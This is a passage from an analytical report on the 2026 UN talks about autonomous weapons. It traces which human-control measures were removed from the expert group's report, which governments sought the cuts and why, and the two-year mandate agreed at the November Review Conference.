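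A third dispute was about the measures themselves. South Korea saw them as examples, not all of which would apply in every situation. Ireland wanted them to be mandatory, because otherwise the text would only restate IHL. Switzerland insisted that states must put the necessary technical and operational measures in place, and that it was not enough for people to assess an attack beforehand.

On 3 September, Robert in den Bosch presented a revised draft. He removed a paragraph against making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, because some delegations rejected the treaty word "shall", and the weaker "should" might have diluted existing duties. He kept the terms in paragraph 39, with clarifications, although some delegations said these were not agreed terms in IHL and had no shared interpretation.

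Many delegations thought the work was nearly done. According to the United Nations transcript, South Korea was ready to accept the draft as it stood, and France and Canada could also accept it. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for continuing and warned against further deletions. Russia welcomed it as a step in the right direction but wanted more changes. The United States thought the draft addressed both prohibitions and regulation and was a solid enough basis for further talks. Its remaining concern was whether the text stated the law correctly, which it described as a technical exercise.

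*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters report published the next day, had a different tone. A senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over six months. Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than to a binding treaty, arguing that IHL already provides a framework, and Russia, India and Turkey supported this. Washington had formally approached at least six governments about the draft.

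### Turkey's statement

According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the afternoon of 4 September that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. It also said that "must" reflects only obligations a state already has, and that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

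Turkey made these points before the final closed meeting, so its statement concerns a text that was about to change, but it still helps show the terms on which one government joined the consensus. On 1 September Turkey had already argued that human control is not a rule of customary law, because neither state practice nor states' sense of legal obligation is sufficiently established. If the elements ever became a treaty, lawyers could cite this statement from the negotiating record against a demanding interpretation.

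### What came out and who asked for it

The Group finished in the early hours of 5 September, but the report counts as adopted on the 4th because the chair had stopped the clock. The Washington Post published the most detailed account of the last day, and news agencies relayed it. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document. UN staff had switched off the cameras, and civil society observers had left the room. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. The American and Russian foreign ministries and the UN did not reply to its questions.

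Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers. A Chinese-language Xinhua report, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), adds that the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to keep up.

The evidence connects some deletions to particular governments much more firmly than others.

| What came out | Who asked for it |
|---|---|
| References to predictability and reliability | The United States and Russia, according to the Post's report |
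| Ethical considerations | The United States and Russia, according to the Post's report |
| Human review, before an attack, of targets that AI has identified | The United States and Russia, according to the Post's report |
| References to international law as a whole | Turkey and the United States, in open session on 1 September |
| The paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons | Delegations that rejected "shall", which the chair did not name |
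| Explainability and traceability | Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text; India had called both terms subjective in 2025 |
| References to design and development | Human Rights Watch names the same two states; India had opposed duties at these stages in 2025 |
| Limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters | No government that the public accounts name; the United States and Turkey had both raised doubts about the measure |

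Turkey's statement of 4 September still referred to the measure on mission parameters, which was (c) in the July draft. Later that month, France listed limits on changes to mission parameters among the elements missing from the report. The measure therefore seems to have been dropped on the final evening.

Measure (a) lost its reference to ethics and, if the Post's account is right, the review of targets before an attack. Neither France nor Human Rights Watch listed the limits on area and time in (b) or the means of deactivation in (d) among the losses. Panama regretted more generally that guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice had been removed.

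The report kept human judgement and control as a requirement. Presenting it to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference (transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), in den Bosch said that it specified how people exercise control and judgement and which measures support them. It also contained measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, so the earlier stages were not dropped entirely. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

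### Whether the objection is to vagueness or to being bound

Negotiators in Geneva kept the general requirement for human control but dropped several of the specific measures. A government that objected only to the vagueness of "human control" should have been glad to replace it with such measures.

The American delegation had given its reasons on 1 September. It said that control and judgement are part of complying with IHL but are not, and should not be, legal rules or standards. Because the terms have no legal status, it said, states need a shared understanding of how they are using them. It would have preferred a longer list of measures for each state to choose from, since states have different treaty obligations and implement them in different ways. If the text instead named measures that are always necessary, the delegation held that each had to follow from the rules on distinction,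 proportionality and precautions in attack. It had difficulty seeing how (c) and (d) followed from those rules.

This position is consistent, because a state can ask for a list of useful measures without treating every item as a duty. Some items would be impractical as duties in certain cases. For example, nobody has time to deactivate a missile that flies for ten seconds. Turkey similarly argued that weapons must be able to complete a mission or protect themselves when an enemy jams their communications. A strict version of (c) might interfere with that.

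But the position fits badly with the United States' warning in May 2025 that under the chair's phrase each state would follow its own policies. States choosing freely from a long list would do the same. The listed measures would be clearer than the phrase, so everyone would know what a state had chosen, but two officers using the Harpy could still be working under very different limits.

Russia's reasons had less to do with wording. At the September preparatory meeting, it said that existing international law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It also thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia called human control important for compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. A government with this view would reject a common list of compulsory measures,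 however precise its wording.

Some of the deletions do fit an objection to vagueness. "Ethical considerations" is more open to interpretation than "human judgement", and experts can disagree about when a machine's behaviour counts as explainable. The chair had tried to clarify the terms in paragraph 39, but a delegation could honestly think the clarification was not good enough.

Vagueness is a poor explanation for other deletions. It is fairly clear what it means for a person to review a target before an attack, or for a weapon not to change its own mission parameters. A limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had proposed to drop, is clearer still, because anyone can count strikes. Turkey and Italy objected to what this limit would do. Turkey supported dropping it, arguing that planners cannot usefully fix the number in advance when several platforms attack together. Italy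 thought the limit would not provide effective control and might encourage states to acquire more systems.

In May 2025 South Korea was willing to keep the disputed terms if the text explained them. On 3 September 2026 it had an explanation and accepted the draft, while the United States had the same explanation and wanted further changes. The two countries' interests differ in many other ways, but South Korea behaved much more like a government whose main problem was unclear language.

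According to Xinhua's account of the Post's report, several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive resemble the passages removed in Geneva. The United States could therefore hardly have considered all such requirements too unclear to follow. It may have wanted to remain free to change them. In June President Trump had ordered the directive updated within 90 days, but by late September the government had not published a new version.

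The report was not going to be binding, so fear of an immediate legal duty cannot explain the deletions either. But its elements could become the starting text for a treaty, and Reuters found that Washington wanted guidelines instead. A government that expects the elements to become treaty text may contest their wording almost as strongly as it would contest a treaty article.

The two objections can also reinforce each other, because an unclear term is a bigger risk in a text that might later bind the state. The United States put effort into explaining how control and judgement relate, and at the preparatory meeting it praised the resulting paragraphs as an important advance. Overall, though, the deletions suggest that Washington objected more to being bound to common measures than to imprecision. For Moscow, being bound seems to have been nearly the whole objection.

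The American complaint that the standard neglects the early stages of a weapon's development has also become harder to defend. In 2018 the United States wanted states to consider human involvement from research to use. In September 2026 it wanted to tie control and judgement to the rules on attacks, while noting that measures taken before use could count. Like India, it would let design decisions help satisfy the standard but did not accept a duty governing how they are made.

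India's position is harder to classify. Its condition in September 2025 was a common interpretation, and the new text said that control may be direct or indirect, which suits India's own reading. At the preparatory meeting, India called the elements a strong and carefully balanced foundation and wanted the Review Conference to endorse them. But it asked for a mandate to continue deliberations and compare how states put the elements into practice, not for treaty negotiations. Apparently, the clearer wording met much of India's objection to the term but did not make India ready to be bound by it.

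### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow. On 21 November, a day after the conference was due to end, they gave the Group two more years. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the Group is to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and again argued that existing IHL covers the technology.

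The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, which required only elements of an instrument, but it may also prolong the dispute about wording. A government might accept a loosely defined phrase in guidelines but want a strict definition of it in a protocol. Until the drafters know which of the two they are writing, cautious delegations will probably treat every sentence as potentially binding.

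Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Varella counted over 40 states in favour when the March session began and over 70 when it ended. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them. By 5 September 76 states were in favour, including 70 parties, a majority of the Convention's members. In November the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The November figure covers a broader group than the earlier ones, so some of the increase may not reflect governments changing their minds.

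Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. In September, Switzerland had said that merely extending the discussions would not match the urgency of the issue. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and said it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiations immediately, and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.
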